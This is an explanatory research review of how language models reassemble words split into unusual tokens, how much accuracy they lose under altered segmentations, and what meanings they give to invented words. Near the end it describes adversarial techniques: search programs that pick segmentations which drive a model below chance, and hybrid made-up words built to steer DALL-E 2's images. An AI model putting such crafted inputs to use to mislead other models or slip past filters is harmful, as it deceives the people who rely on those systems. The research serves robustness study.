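1. Run the model on [po, or] and save the output of attention at "or" in one layer.
2. Run the model on [err, or], but replace the output of attention at the same place with the saved one.
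3. Let the remaining layers run normally.
4. Measure how closely the final hidden state resembles that of the intact word "poor".

The result is a percentage, where 0% means the exchange had no effect and 100% means [err, or] would produce a representation of "poor" as good as the one from [po, or]. Over 6,409 such pairs, exchanging the attention output in layer 1 closed 53% of the gap, and no other single component had a larger effect. Busigin and Pinter count layers from 0, so layer 1 is the model's second layer. Three of its attention heads accounted for most of the effect, together closing 39% of the gap.

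Attention also connects separate words, so the researchers repeated the exchange with word pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat". The exchange closed 6.2% of the gap for these pairs, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure. Layer-1 attention matters about eight times as much when the two tokens belong to one word.

One experiment isolated the MLP's role by comparing split words with the same first piece. For example, reassembly succeeds for [fo, lder], with a canonicity of 0.94, but fails for [fo, od], with 0.51. Attention passes on nearly the same information about "fo" in both cases, and swapping its output closed only 1% of the gap, while swapping the output of the layer-1 MLP closed 53%. Attention therefore delivers information about the first piece, and the MLP determines the result of combining it with the second.

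The exchanges changed the model's predictions as well as its hidden states. Before the attention exchange, a failed split such as [err, or] had the same most likely next token as the other word in its pair, here "poor", in 3.5% of cases. After the exchange, this rose to 27.6%, compared with 3.9% when the attention output came from an unrelated word. The successful splits themselves matched in 60.4% of cases. Changing one component in one layer can thus redirect many predictions, but it does not fully reproduce the effect of a successful split.

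Busigin and Pinter dispute Kaplan and colleagues' description of the MLP as retrieving a stored word from the inner lexicon. When they varied the strength of the layer-1 MLP's output, canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 with no output to 0.95 at normal strength, then declined. They argue that a lookup would have produced a sudden jump.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. Changing the strength of an output reveals little about how the MLP computed it, since adding a stored vector at half strength could also have half the effect. The disagreement is also narrower than the word "retrieve" suggests, because Kaplan and colleagues call their lexicon "soft" and assume that several vectors combine to form a word.

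### Longer words and other models

Words in more than two pieces take more layers, but the number rises slowly after the third piece. In Llama-2-7B, the hidden state at the last token contains most of what the model needs by layer 2 for words in two pieces and by layer 6 for words in six. The step from two pieces to three adds about three layers, and each further piece adds less than one.

The middle pieces help by passing information along. Busigin and Pinter compared splits such as [ant, ic, ipa, tion] and [part, ic, ipa, tion], which differ only in their first piece. They replaced the hidden states of the middle pieces in a successful run with those from a failed one. Canonicity fell even though the middle tokens were identical, so their hidden states must have carried information about the first piece. The loss reached 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words.

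All twelve models in the study used the same division of labour between attention and MLP, but some took much longer. The difference followed the way a model encodes the position of its tokens. Rotary encoding (RoPE) and ALiBi give attention access to the distance between two tokens. Older models instead learn a separate vector for each position in the text. The table lists the layer by which 80% of the gap had closed:

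| Position encoding | Models | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 6 | 1–3 | 2–5 | 5–6 |
| ALiBi | 1 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Learned positions | 5 | 5–10 | 8–14 | 11–17 |

Busigin and Pinter suspect that a model with relative distances can find the preceding piece in a single step, while one with learned positions must first identify which token that is. They haven't tested this explanation. The difference did not match differences in model size, tokenizer or training data. GPT-J shares its tokenizer with GPT-2 but uses RoPE, and it finished combining two-piece words by layer 1.

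None of the twelve models has more than about seven billion parameters, and none is newer than Google's Gemma 2 from 2024. It is unknown whether the same layers reassemble words in the much larger models of 2026.

### Predicting a failure from the early layers

If detokenization happens in the first few layers, its success or failure should already be visible there. Busigin and Pinter tested this with a probe. They ranked split words by canonicity and kept the highest and lowest fifths. They averaged the layer-2 hidden states of each group and used the difference between the two averages as a direction. The further a new word's hidden state lies in this direction, the higher its predicted chance of successful detokenization.

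They report the probe's accuracy as AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random successful split above a random failed one, so guessing gives 0.5. In Llama-2-7B, the probe scored 0.94 on isolated words, and a version trained on words inside Wikipedia sentences scored 0.97. The direction learned from isolated words still scored 0.91 on new words in sentences. Across all twelve models, scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in context.

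These numbers cover only the easiest cases, because the researchers left out the middle 60% of words, where success and failure are hardest to tell apart. The probe also predicts a later hidden state rather than a wrong answer. But it needs only the first layers, so a system could in principle use it to flag a badly assembled word before the model starts to write.

### Recovering words from single letters

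*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* takes the splitting to its limit and gives models questions in which every letter is a separate token. It examines whether a model then works with the letters directly or first rebuilds the words. The researchers compared the hidden states with the embedding table and noted the five closest tokens at each position. Their word-recovery score for a layer is the share of the question's normal tokens that appear anywhere among these:

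R = |T ∩ P| / |T|

Here T is the set of tokens that the tokenizer would normally produce, and P is the set of tokens read from the hidden states. The score counts a token wherever it appears in the question, which could inflate the result. A stricter version, which counts a token only if it appears at the position of its own letters, gave slightly lower values but the same overall pattern.

A high score doesn't prove that the model uses the recovered words, so the researchers also removed them. For a token t with the output vector w, they changed each hidden state h over the letters of that token:

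h ← h − (h · w) w

If w has length 1, this subtracts exactly the part of h that points towards the token. Removing the words from the early layers onwards reduced accuracy substantially, while removing them only in later layers had little effect. The models thus seem to rely on the recovered words more in early layers than in later ones. The researchers don't report removing unrelated directions for comparison, so some of the lost accuracy may come from changing h at all rather than from removing the words.

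In a further experiment, the researchers prevented the letters of each word from attending to one another. Doing this in the first five layers lowered every model's recovery scores. In one example, they did it only for the letters of "France" in a question about the country's capital. The probability of "Paris" fell from over 99.9% to 18%, with "Rome" at 17% and "Berlin" at 12%. The model's most likely answers were still capital cities, but it could no longer reliably identify the country.

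The results contain a puzzle, which is easiest to see on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions:

| Model | Accuracy with normal tokens (%) | Change with single letters (points) | Highest recovery score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8 | −3.5 | 96.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6 | −2.3 | 53.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.6 | −35.8 | 69.9 |

Qwen2.5-7B recovers fewer words than Llama-3.2-3B but loses far less accuracy, and the same is true of the other three question sets. This suggests that word recovery isn't the only thing that protects a model.

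Part of the answer may be the layer at which a model recovers words. The table gives each model's best layer, but Llama-3.2-3B recovers only about a quarter of the words in its early layers. It recovers most of the rest in the middle and late layers, where removing them makes little difference. However, Mistral-7B recovers words in much the same way as Qwen2.5-7B and still loses 58.4 points on ARC-Easy.

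Within a model family, larger models lose fewer points. Qwen2.5 loses 24.5 points with 1.5 billion parameters, 6.7 with 3 billion and 2.3 with 7 billion. Size cannot explain the gap between families, because Qwen2.5-3B is about as large as Llama-3.2-3B.

The score may also miss some words that a model has rebuilt. Qwen2.5-7B recovers 86% of two-letter tokens but only 39% of those with five or more letters, compared with 72% for Llama-3.2-3B. If Qwen represents longer words with vectors that differ from those in its embedding table, it could have rebuilt words that the score doesn't count. The researchers tested several differences in model design, and none explained the gap between model families.

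### How training changes the effect of a cut

Models normally see only canonical tokenizations in training, so their ability to cope with other cuts must develop as a by-product. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, followed this development in OLMo-2-7B, whose developers have published versions from different stages of its training. They gave each version programming tasks in normal and in randomly altered tokenizations. At the last token of the task, they measured the displacement between the two hidden states:

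x = h_altered − h_canonical

The displacement would be zero if how a text is split into tokens made no difference to the model. During training, the average displacement shrank in every layer except the last, where it grew. The model therefore learns to treat different splits of a text more alike in most layers, but never identically, and the remaining differences are large enough to change some of its answers.

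Part of the growth in the last layer may reflect only a change of scale. Jain and colleagues measured absolute distances, and in this model the values labelled as the last layer differ from those before them only by a normalization step, which rescales the hidden state and involves no attention or MLP. Typos produced the same pattern, so it isn't specific to unusual cuts.

A second test measured how much of a text the model can still make out when the text is split into unusual tokens. The researchers showed the model a passage in altered tokens, then the same passage in normal tokens, and told it that the two were identical. The model's average surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct next token, was about 2.5 without the altered copy and about 0.06 with it. These values correspond to typical probabilities of about 8% and 94% for each correct token. The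 benefit of the altered copy increased during training. However, a model can repeat a text without understanding it, so the test mainly shows that the model can match the two versions.

### Words with no token of their own

Canonicity needs an intact word as a reference, so Busigin and Pinter study only words that have a single token. They point out that this excludes the rare words, technical terms and names for which detokenization probably matters most. It also excludes most constructed words, which rarely have a token of their own. The fitted probe could be applied to these words, but nobody has tested whether its predictions would hold.

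There is less evidence on multi-token words, and most of it concerns real ones. Feucht and colleagues examined only known names and list plausible fictional towns among the cases they left open. In one experiment, Kaplan and colleagues shuffled the tokens of real words to create nonwords, then tested whether a classifier could tell the two groups apart from the hidden state of the last token. Its accuracy reached 89% on Llama-2-7B. It misclassified some rare real words, such as "Unitarianism", as nonwords, and some nonwords, such as "nonwith" and "quadruropic", as real words. The hidden states thus contain information about whether a string is a familiar word, but that information is least reliable for nonwords that resemble real ones.

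To read a fused string such as "movestable" as "moves table", a model has to detach the s from the token "stable" and attach it to "move". Joining the tokens [move, stable] would not help. None of these studies tested whether a model can regroup letters across tokens.

*Defragmenting Language Models* (Mehta, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the case of an unfamiliar word, because it studies words that are split into several tokens, in fourteen languages. The researchers found that models often assemble such words from left to right, forming shorter units along the way. For instance, the name "Layla" is split into [L, ay, la]. The researchers could read "Lay" from the hidden state at "ay" in the first layer, and "Layla" from the hidden state at "la" in the fifth. The method worked less well for languages that a model does not officially support, and generally for smaller models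 too.

This suggests that an invented word could mislead a model if a familiar beginning forms a unit but the complete word never does, as might happen with "superb" in "superbizarre". Mehta and colleagues studied only words from existing text, so this remains a conjecture.

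## How much accuracy is lost when the same text is cut differently?

A model that fails to reassemble a word may still answer correctly, because the rest of the sentence can make up for it. To measure the effect on accuracy, researchers give a model the same test questions in canonical and non-canonical tokens and compare its scores. The text is the same, so a consistent change in accuracy must come from the segmentation. Jain and colleagues control the comparison especially well by changing only the tokens of the task and leaving the markers around the user's message in their normal tokens.

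Cutting the same text differently usually changes the number of tokens as well as their boundaries. The toy tokenizer splits "lowest" into two tokens, [low, est], while splitting it into single letters gives six. A lower score could therefore be partly due to the longer input, and ruling this out requires a separate control.

### Twenty benchmarks in English

The main English results come from *Broken Tokens?*, which covers three instruction-tuned models, meaning models trained to respond to requests, and 20 benchmarks. For the random cuts, the researchers took each canonical token and drew one of its possible segmentations, all with equal probability. The new sequence kept the old boundaries and usually gained extra ones. They also tested single characters. Their measure is retention:

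retention = accuracy with altered tokens / accuracy with canonical tokens

For example, Qwen2.5-7B solved 87.3% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K with canonical tokens and 81.2% with random cuts, a retention of 93.0%. The averages over all 20 benchmarks were as follows:

| Model | Retention with random cuts (%) | Retention with single characters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.4 | 90.8 |
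| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7 | 79.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1 | 62.0 |

Three models of similar size lose between 7% and 27% of their accuracy when the text is cut at random. The models with higher ordinary accuracy lose less, and the researchers infer that stronger models are more robust, though three models are weak evidence for that.

The averages also hide large differences between tasks. Random cuts lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by only 2.2 points on ARC-Easy but by 16.8 on Winograd, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to.

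Retention, the share of its original accuracy that a model keeps, understates losses on multiple-choice tests because random guessing earns some points. When the text was split into single characters, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 85.4% to 36.4%, a retention of 43%. Guessing among four options would give an accuracy of about 25%, so the model kept only 11 of the 60 points it had scored above that level.

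To test finer and coarser cuts, the researchers made the tokenizer skip each merge with a fixed probability, from 10% to 90% in different tests. They grouped the results by how many times longer the new sequence was than the canonical one. Average retention fell as the sequences grew longer, and the correlation was statistically significant.

### Cuts that improve the score

Canonical tokens are not always the best ones for a task. The researchers built four tests in which spelling or digits matter and gave them to Llama-3.1-8B:

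| Task | Canonical tokens (%) | Other tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Counting a letter in a string | 66.5 | 73.5 |
| Finding words whose initials form a given string | 49.7 | 57.4 |
| Choosing the right description of a program | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| Adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers | 36.5 | 70.2 |

The first three tests split text into single characters, but the arithmetic test only moved the boundaries between groups of digits. Llama-3.1's tokenizer forms groups of three from the left, so 8492079913 becomes [849, 207, 991, 3]. The first group then counts tens of millions, whereas in a nine-digit number it would count millions. Grouping from the right gives [8, 492, 079, 913], with boundaries where a person would write commas. A group in a given position from the end then always has the same place value, which probably makes it easier to line up two numbers and carry digits. Both groupings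 produce the same number of tokens, so token count can't explain the 33.7-point gain in accuracy.

Splitting text into single characters doesn't help with every spelling task. It lowered the same Llama model's score by 15.3 points on CUTE, a benchmark about manipulating sentences, words and letters. The gains on the other tests may depend on details of the task, and the researchers had no method for finding the best segmentation in advance.

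### Why base models break down

Only the instruction-tuned models in these experiments were robust. A base model, which has only learned to continue text, writes nonsense when the prompt is split into single-character tokens. One response to a request for a recipe began "I aam glade tio hear". At most 31.7% of the words in such responses from the base versions of OLMo-2 and Llama-3.1 were in a list of 10,000 common English words. Much of the improvement came with supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of instruction tuning, in which a model learns from examples of requests and responses.

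To find out which part of this training matters, the researchers fine-tuned a small base model, Llama-3.2-1B, several times and changed one thing each time. The normal procedure gave a spelling score of 0.786.

- Fine-tuning usually teaches a model to predict only the response. Making it predict the request as well, as in ordinary pretraining, left the robustness intact.
- Replacing the chat markers with the plain labels "Question" and "Answer" also left it intact.
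- Removing all markers between request and response reduced the score to 0.07.
- Keeping the markers but removing the requests reduced it to 0.181. In this version, the first part of a response stood in the user's turn and the model had to write the rest.

The model thus needed to learn that its answer is separate from the user's text and doesn't have to continue it in the same style. From this, the researchers proposed that base and instruction-tuned models both understand the unusual tokens but take them for misspellings. They suggested that a base model continues the text with more misspellings, while an instruction-tuned model answers in clean prose however the request looks.

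Two further tests on Llama-3.1-8B support the first half of this account better than the second. When asked to repeat a word given in single characters, the base model succeeded 90.8% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 92.0%, so the base model recognises the words. The researchers then showed the models a misspelled word in normal tokens next to the correct word in single characters and asked which was misspelled. The base model scored 48.2% and the instruction-tuned model 55.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is consistent with the models treating both words as misspelled, but they would also score about 50% if they were bad at the test. There is no result for the same question with both words in normal tokens.

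Jain and colleagues tested OLMo-2-7B on programming tasks during its training and also found that success on differently tokenized text jumped at supervised fine-tuning. But success with normal tokens jumped at the same stage, so part of what looks like new robustness may be a general improvement in following instructions.

### Twenty-seven languages

English is a favourable case because tokenizer vocabularies contain many whole English words and training data contains more English than any other language. *Broken Tokens?* found that Qwen2.5-7B also lost little accuracy when Chinese text was split into single characters, dropping 3.6 points on a knowledge test and 2.0 in mathematics, but the other two models don't officially support Chinese.

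*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* extends the experiment to 27 languages and six tasks. The average losses, relative to the score with canonical tokens, were these:

| Model | Loss with random cuts (%) | Loss with single characters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4 | 16.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.9 | 20.9 |

The same Llama model lost only 12.3% under random cuts in English. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because both the tasks and the cuts differ. The multilingual researchers drew from all possible segmentations, including those that remove canonical boundaries. A random cut could therefore change "northeastern" from [n, ort, he, astern] to [north, eastern], if both tokens exist, which further splitting could never do.

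As the cuts became finer, Qwen3-8B kept nearly all its accuracy in English and remained stable in French, Portuguese and Russian, but it lost more accuracy in Basque, Dutch and Hungarian.

The researchers link these differences to fragmentation. For a translated set of school science questions, they fitted a logistic regression to the individual answers:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·c + d·f

Here p is the probability of a correct answer with altered tokens, c is 1 if the model answered correctly with canonical tokens and 0 otherwise, and f is the number of canonical tokens per word. For English, d was −1.11, so 0.1 more tokens per word lowered the odds of a correct answer by about a tenth. For Chinese, d was −0.97, but for Basque and Italian it was only about −0.14. This regression compares questions within one language, so it supports the claim about differences between languages only indirectly.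 Rare words may account for part of the link between f and accuracy, as in the correlations of Pawar and colleagues, and c can only partly correct for that.

A model can lose little accuracy without being robust if its tokenizer already cuts the text almost into single characters. Qwen3's tokenizer does this in nine languages, so the researchers left them out of the main comparison. A typical Gujarati sentence has about 13 valid segmentations with this tokenizer and about 10⁶⁰ with Gemma's. Splitting the Gujarati science questions into single characters lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 1.5 points and Gemma-3-12B's by 10.4. But Qwen3-8B started from a lower score, 54.3% against 60.8%, and the split changed its input much less.

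The researchers also controlled for length by repeating the science questions with altered sequences at most 5% longer than the canonical ones. Accuracy still fell from 78.9% to 71.1% in Hungarian and from 78.3% to 73.0% in Arabic, so longer inputs can't fully explain the loss. Accuracy hardly changed in English (88.0% versus 87.9%) and rose slightly in French. The average loss across the 24 languages with results was 2.8 points. Sequences this close in length probably share most of their tokens with the canonical ones, so the control can't show how much of the loss under heavier cutting is due to length.

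### Short answers and multiple choice

The English and multilingual results seem to conflict on whether accuracy falls more on short-answer or multiple-choice tasks. In English, all three models retained 2 to 5 percentage points more accuracy on short-answer tasks. The researchers suggest that a model writing a longer answer produces normal tokens that it can then rely on. In the multilingual experiments, random cuts reduced every model's accuracy more on short-answer tasks than on multiple choice.

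The choice of tasks explains some of this. The English average covers nine short-answer tasks, while the multilingual one covers only MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, and MLQA, where the model copies an answer from a passage. Accuracy also fell more on GSM8K, the English counterpart of MGSM, than on the average short-answer task for all three models tested in English. In MLQA the answer is typically only a few words, so the model has little of its own generated text to rely on.

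Guessing probably explains more. All four multilingual multiple-choice tests have four options, so a confused model still scores about 25%, while on a short-answer task it scores close to zero. A fairer measure of the loss leaves out the part of the score that guessing would provide:

adjusted loss = (canonical accuracy − altered accuracy) / (canonical accuracy − 25)

Applied to the average scores under random cuts, this gives a different picture:

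| Model | Short answer, loss (%) | Multiple choice, loss (%) | Multiple choice, adjusted loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.0 | 22.7 | 35.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.0 | 9.1 | 14.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 11.3 | 9.3 | 13.9 |

After the adjustment, Llama and Gemma lose more accuracy on multiple choice, as in the English results, and the gap for Qwen almost disappears. The same adjustment would make the English multiple-choice losses larger, so it doesn't create a new conflict there. The adjustment is approximate because a model that names none of the four letters scores zero instead of 25%. When the text was split into single characters, Gemma lost more on multiple choice even before the adjustment, 23.1% against 16.6%.

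How researchers collect the answers may affect the loss of accuracy as much as the type of question does. Both studies required the model to write the letter of its chosen answer without any reasoning. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) instead compared the probabilities that a Llama model with eight billion parameters gave to the possible answers. They also put ten solved examples in normal tokens before each question. Random cuts lowered the model's accuracy by 1.9 to 7.4 points on five multiple-choice tests that also appear in *Broken Tokens?*, where Llama-3.1-8B lost 9.6 to 14.2 points. Since several conditions differed, it is unclear which of them reduced the loss.

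### Trying several segmentations

A model can also solve a problem it otherwise fails when the text is segmented differently. Jain and colleagues use this in what they call retokenization sampling, which gives the model many segmentations of the same problem and always picks the most probable next token. The same input then always produces the same output, so any differences between the answers come from the segmentation.

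Their measure, pass@retok(k), is the chance that at least one of k segmentations leads to a correct solution. If c of n tested segmentations succeed, it is

pass@retok(k) = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The researchers used up to 151 segmentations per problem. If three of them succeed, a single try has a 2% chance, ten tries have 19% and fifty have 70%.

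With OLMo-2-7B, the curve rose with k on school mathematics, on the same problems written as programming tasks, and on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. On HumanEval, the model solved some problems with altered segmentations that it never solved with temperature sampling in the same number of attempts. Temperature sampling, the usual way of getting varied answers, keeps the canonical input and picks output tokens at random according to their probabilities.

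Successful segmentations can be very rare. The researchers tried 256 segmentations of each of five HumanEval problems and found 13 successes for one problem, four for another and one for each of the other three. Small changes to these segmentations produced 459 more successes, all for three of the five problems. Some successful segmentations therefore have many similar ones that also succeed, while others seem to be isolated.

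Temperature sampling nevertheless solved more problems overall and took less computation, since altered prompts contain more tokens. Even adding typos to the prompt worked better than changing its segmentation. All three methods need a way to recognise the correct solution. Automatic tests can do this for programs, but mathematics problems usually come without them, so a user would still have to choose between conflicting answers.

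### Larger models and the frontier

Most of these results come from models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. In the multilingual experiments, the average loss of Qwen3 on mathematics fell from 21.1% with 4 billion parameters to 16.2% with 14 billion. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, tested a wider range of sizes by giving GSM8K problems to models in single characters:

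| Model | Normal tokens (%) | Single characters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.9 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.3 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.9 | 86.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2 | 86.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 94.6 | 91.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.6 | 93.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.8 | 69.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6 | 88.3 |

Larger models generally lose much less accuracy, although Llama-3.1-70B loses more than Qwen3-14B. Even a small loss can be a large relative increase in errors. Qwen3-32B lost only 2.6 percentage points of accuracy when the text was split into single characters instead of normal tokens, but its error rate rose by about 60%, from 4.4% to 7.0%.

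Zhuo and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning and found no mention of the strange tokens and no attempt to rewrite the problem in normal ones. This fits the evidence in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* that models rebuild words internally.

Nobody appears to have published the same kind of test on a closed frontier model. Companies normally accept only text and tokenize it themselves, so outside researchers can't choose the tokens. The nearest evidence comes from Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who added one typo to 10% of the words in four benchmarks in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*. Replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key reduced the average accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 90.8% to 81.5%, and swapping two letters reduced it to 85.8%. With extended reasoning switched on, accuracy fell further,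 from 90.5% to 75.8% with replaced letters and 81.8% with swapped letters.

Zhu and colleagues attribute such losses mainly to fragmentation, but their control experiment gives this only weak support. They compared 500 mathematics problems containing typos with problems lengthened to the same number of tokens by adding neutral words. Llama-3.1-8B scored 64.2% with wrong-key typos, 68.2% with swapped letters and 66.2% with the neutral words. Swapped letters fragmented the text as much as wrong-key typos did, yet the model scored higher with them than with the neutral words. Typos also remove information. Numbers contributed most to the failures on mathematics problems, and a mistyped digit can change the problem.

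GPT-5.4 is already several versions behind OpenAI's current model. Among open models with at most 70 billion parameters, larger ones lose less accuracy under random cuts. This trend suggests that the strongest models of late 2026 would lose little, but that is an extrapolation.

### Why an average says little about the worst case

A small average loss is compatible with a segmentation that makes the model fail on every single question. Let qᵢ be the share of the segmentations of question i that lead to a wrong answer. For N questions,

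average accuracy = 1 − (q₁ + … + q_N) / N

worst-case accuracy = share of questions with qᵢ = 0

If one in every hundred segmentations of each question fails, average accuracy is 99%, but someone who can choose the segmentation can reduce it to zero. Random tests are unlikely to reveal this. With five random draws per question, as in the multilingual experiments, a test would include a failing segmentation only about 5% of the time. More draws help little if failures are much rarer. Even if only one segmentation in a billion fails, a sentence with 10⁶⁰ segmentations has 10⁵¹ that fail.

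Steger and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model, using only canonical tokens, on multiple-choice questions about the letters in words. It answered 94.0% correctly with canonical tokens and 64.2% with random cuts. When a search program selected cuts that favoured a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 6.1%, far below chance. Testing only random cuts would have missed most of this loss. Fine-tuning on varied segmentations raised accuracy on the selected cuts to as much as 69.6%. The model is small and the questions depend on spelling, so the loss may be smaller for larger models and other tasks.

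Someone who can only type text can't freely choose where the tokenizer cuts it, but can build a word that the tokenizer will cut misleadingly. Such a word is also chosen for its effect, so the average accuracy loss under random cuts doesn't limit how badly a model may misread it.

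## What meaning does a model give to a made-up word?

"Superbizarre" is the best-known invented word that a tokenizer splits misleadingly. A reader recognises "super" and "bizarre" and takes the word as harsh criticism. BERT's WordPiece tokenizer takes "superb" first and leaves "izarre", so the model starts from a token that means high praise. In *Superbizarre Is Not Superb*, Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze (2021) measured how much such splits distort the meanings BERT gives to rare words. BERT dates from 2018, so their results are out of date, but the design is still useful because it splits the same words in two different ways.

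### Stored and computed meanings

People may store the meaning of a complex word such as "finalize" as a whole or compute it from the stem and the ending. Hofmann and colleagues argue that a language model can do both, but computes a meaning only if it has none stored. If a word has its own token, the model can store the meaning in that token's embedding vector. If the tokenizer splits the word, the model can still store the meaning in its weights, provided the pieces occurred together often enough in training. This second kind of storage resembles the inner lexicon that Kaplan and colleagues later found in Llama-2.

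Five verbs ending in "-ize" illustrate the difference:

| Word | BERT's tokens | Occurrences in English Wikipedia | Source of the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| stabilize | stabilize | not given | the token's own vector |
| finalize | final, ##ize | 2,540 | the model's weights |
| mobilize | mob, ##ili, ##ze | 6,904 | the model's weights |
| tribalize | tribal, ##ize | 0 | computed from the pieces |
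| templatize | te, ##mp, ##lat, ##ize | 0 | computed from the pieces |

BERT's tokenizer splits "mobilize" poorly, but the word appeared thousands of times in training, so the model could learn what its three pieces mean together. For "templatize", the model must infer a meaning from the pieces alone. A poor split should therefore harm rare and new words much more than frequent ones.

To test this, the researchers needed the meanings of many words that no dictionary lists, so they inferred them from the texts in which the words occurred. They collected 239,727 complex words from Amazon reviews, 97,410 from scientific papers and 85,362 from Reddit. For each word, they calculated what share of its appearances were in positive rather than negative reviews, in physics rather than computer science papers, or in entertainment rather than discussion forums. They ranked the words by this share and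 used the top and bottom thirds as two classes. They then had the model predict a word's class from the word alone.

One version of the model split words with BERT's normal tokenizer. The other, DelBERT, had the same vocabulary but split each word into its stem, prefixes and suffixes. Hofmann and colleagues trained each version 20 times from different random starting points. They also trained versions of DelBERT in which one meaningless vector replaced either all affixes or all stems. The scores are F1, which combines the share of words assigned to a class that belong there with the share of the class's words that the model found. Guessing would give about 0.5.

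| Model | Amazon reviews | Scientific papers | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DelBERT | .639 | .723 | .701 |
| BERT | .624 | .700 | .664 |
| Stems only | .573 | .697 | .684 |
| Affixes only | .539 | .603 | .596 |

DelBERT scored highest on all three datasets, by 1.5 to 3.7 points. The scores varied so little across the 20 runs that chance can't explain the gap. The task leaves little room for a larger one, since people who classified 100 words from each dataset were right only 71% to 78% of the time. On Reddit words, the version given only the stem did better than BERT with the whole word. BERT's normal way of splitting words apparently made the stem so hard to recognise that the information from the affixes didn't make up for it.

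DelBERT's advantage disappeared for frequent words, as the theory predicts. BERT matched or beat DelBERT on every dataset for words that occurred more than 500 times, and DelBERT's gains came from rarer words.

The comparison measures more than the effect of where words are split. DelBERT also puts a hyphen between prefix and stem, which may itself help the model recognise the stem. Its segmentation method restores letters that a suffix has displaced, so "isotopize" yields "isotope" rather than "isotop".

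Batsuren, Vylomova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Subword Tokenization*, extended the question to four models. They wrote a program that labels a cut as "alien" if at least two of its pieces have no meaning related to the word, as when a tokenizer cuts "jogging" into "j" and "ogging". In one of their tests, a model had to decide whether a definition fitted a word it had not met during training for the task. The table gives the accuracy in percent:

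| Model | Word with its own token | Meaningful pieces | Alien pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 93.3 | 71.4 | 67.2 |
| BERT | 95.3 | 77.0 | 72.4 |
| RoBERTa | 95.6 | 72.4 | 66.8 |
| DeBERTa | 95.9 | 75.5 | 68.4 |

Models score 4 to 7 points lower on words split into alien pieces than on words split into meaningful ones. They score 18 to 23 points lower on words split into meaningful pieces than on words with their own token, a gap three to five times as large. Words with their own token are mostly common, so this larger gap probably reflects how well the models know a word more than how the tokenizer splits it.

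Each column also contains different words, and that alone can change the result. When Batsuren and colleagues tested models on whether two words were related in meaning, average accuracy was 89.6% if both words split into meaningful pieces, 77.7% if both split into alien ones, and 75.4% if each word was a single token. Splitting a word can hardly make it easier to understand than leaving it whole, so the groups must differ in other ways.

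Batsuren and colleagues also replaced familiar words with obscure ones that the tokenizer splits badly. A version of RoBERTa correctly judged that "A person is jogging" follows from a sentence in which a woman jogs. After the researchers changed "jogs" to "embogs" and "jogging" to "shogging", the model still gave this answer a probability of 0.836. The model may have relied on the shared letters, but a reader who knew neither word might have guessed the same from the rest of the sentence.

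### The "hidden vocabulary" of DALL-E 2

Image generators can show what a model associates with a made-up word. Many pass the prompt through CLIP, a model trained on captioned images to give a picture and its description similar vectors. CLIP splits text into pieces with BPE, so the meaning it gives an invented word has to come from those pieces.

Daras and Dimakis (2022), in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, noticed that the garbled writing in images from OpenAI's DALL-E 2 was not entirely random. An image of two farmers talking about vegetables contained the phrase "Apoploe vesrreaitais". When they used the phrase as a prompt, the resulting images showed birds. Another word from the same image, "Vicootes", produced vegetables. They concluded that DALL-E 2 had a hidden vocabulary, and they combined two of its phrases into a prompt that sometimes produced birds eating bugs.

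This vocabulary was unreliable in Daras and Dimakis's own tests. The phrase for bugs produced bugs in about half of the images and mostly other animals in the rest. Even the bird phrase, which they considered much more robust, sometimes produced flying insects when they asked for a different artistic style. Much of the garbled text produced nothing consistent, and they had to experiment a lot to find phrases that worked. They suspected that CLIP's vector for the bird phrase was close to its vector for "bird", but they couldn't check this because they had no access to the model's internals.

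Millière (2022) proposed in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words* that CLIP could have learned to connect some of the tokens in "Apoploe" with birds from captions that use scientific names. The word begins like Apodidae and continues like Ploceidae, the Latin names of the swift and weaver families, and CLIP's tokenizer gives it some of the same tokens as those names. *Do AI systems really have their own secret language?*, an article in The Conversation, also points to Apodidae and notes that DALL-E 2's training data contained many non-English words.

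### Hybrid words and words that only sound right

If pieces of words carry visual associations, someone could combine them into a new word that evokes a chosen image. Millière combined parts of words that mean the same thing in different languages. "Uccoisegeljaros" contains parts of the Italian *uccelli*, the French *oiseaux*, the German *Vögel* and the Spanish *pájaros*, which all mean "birds". The word looks like nonsense to most readers, but DALL-E 2 generated images of birds from it. Combining words from a single language also worked. "Happeerful", from "happy" and "cheerful", produced images of smiling people.

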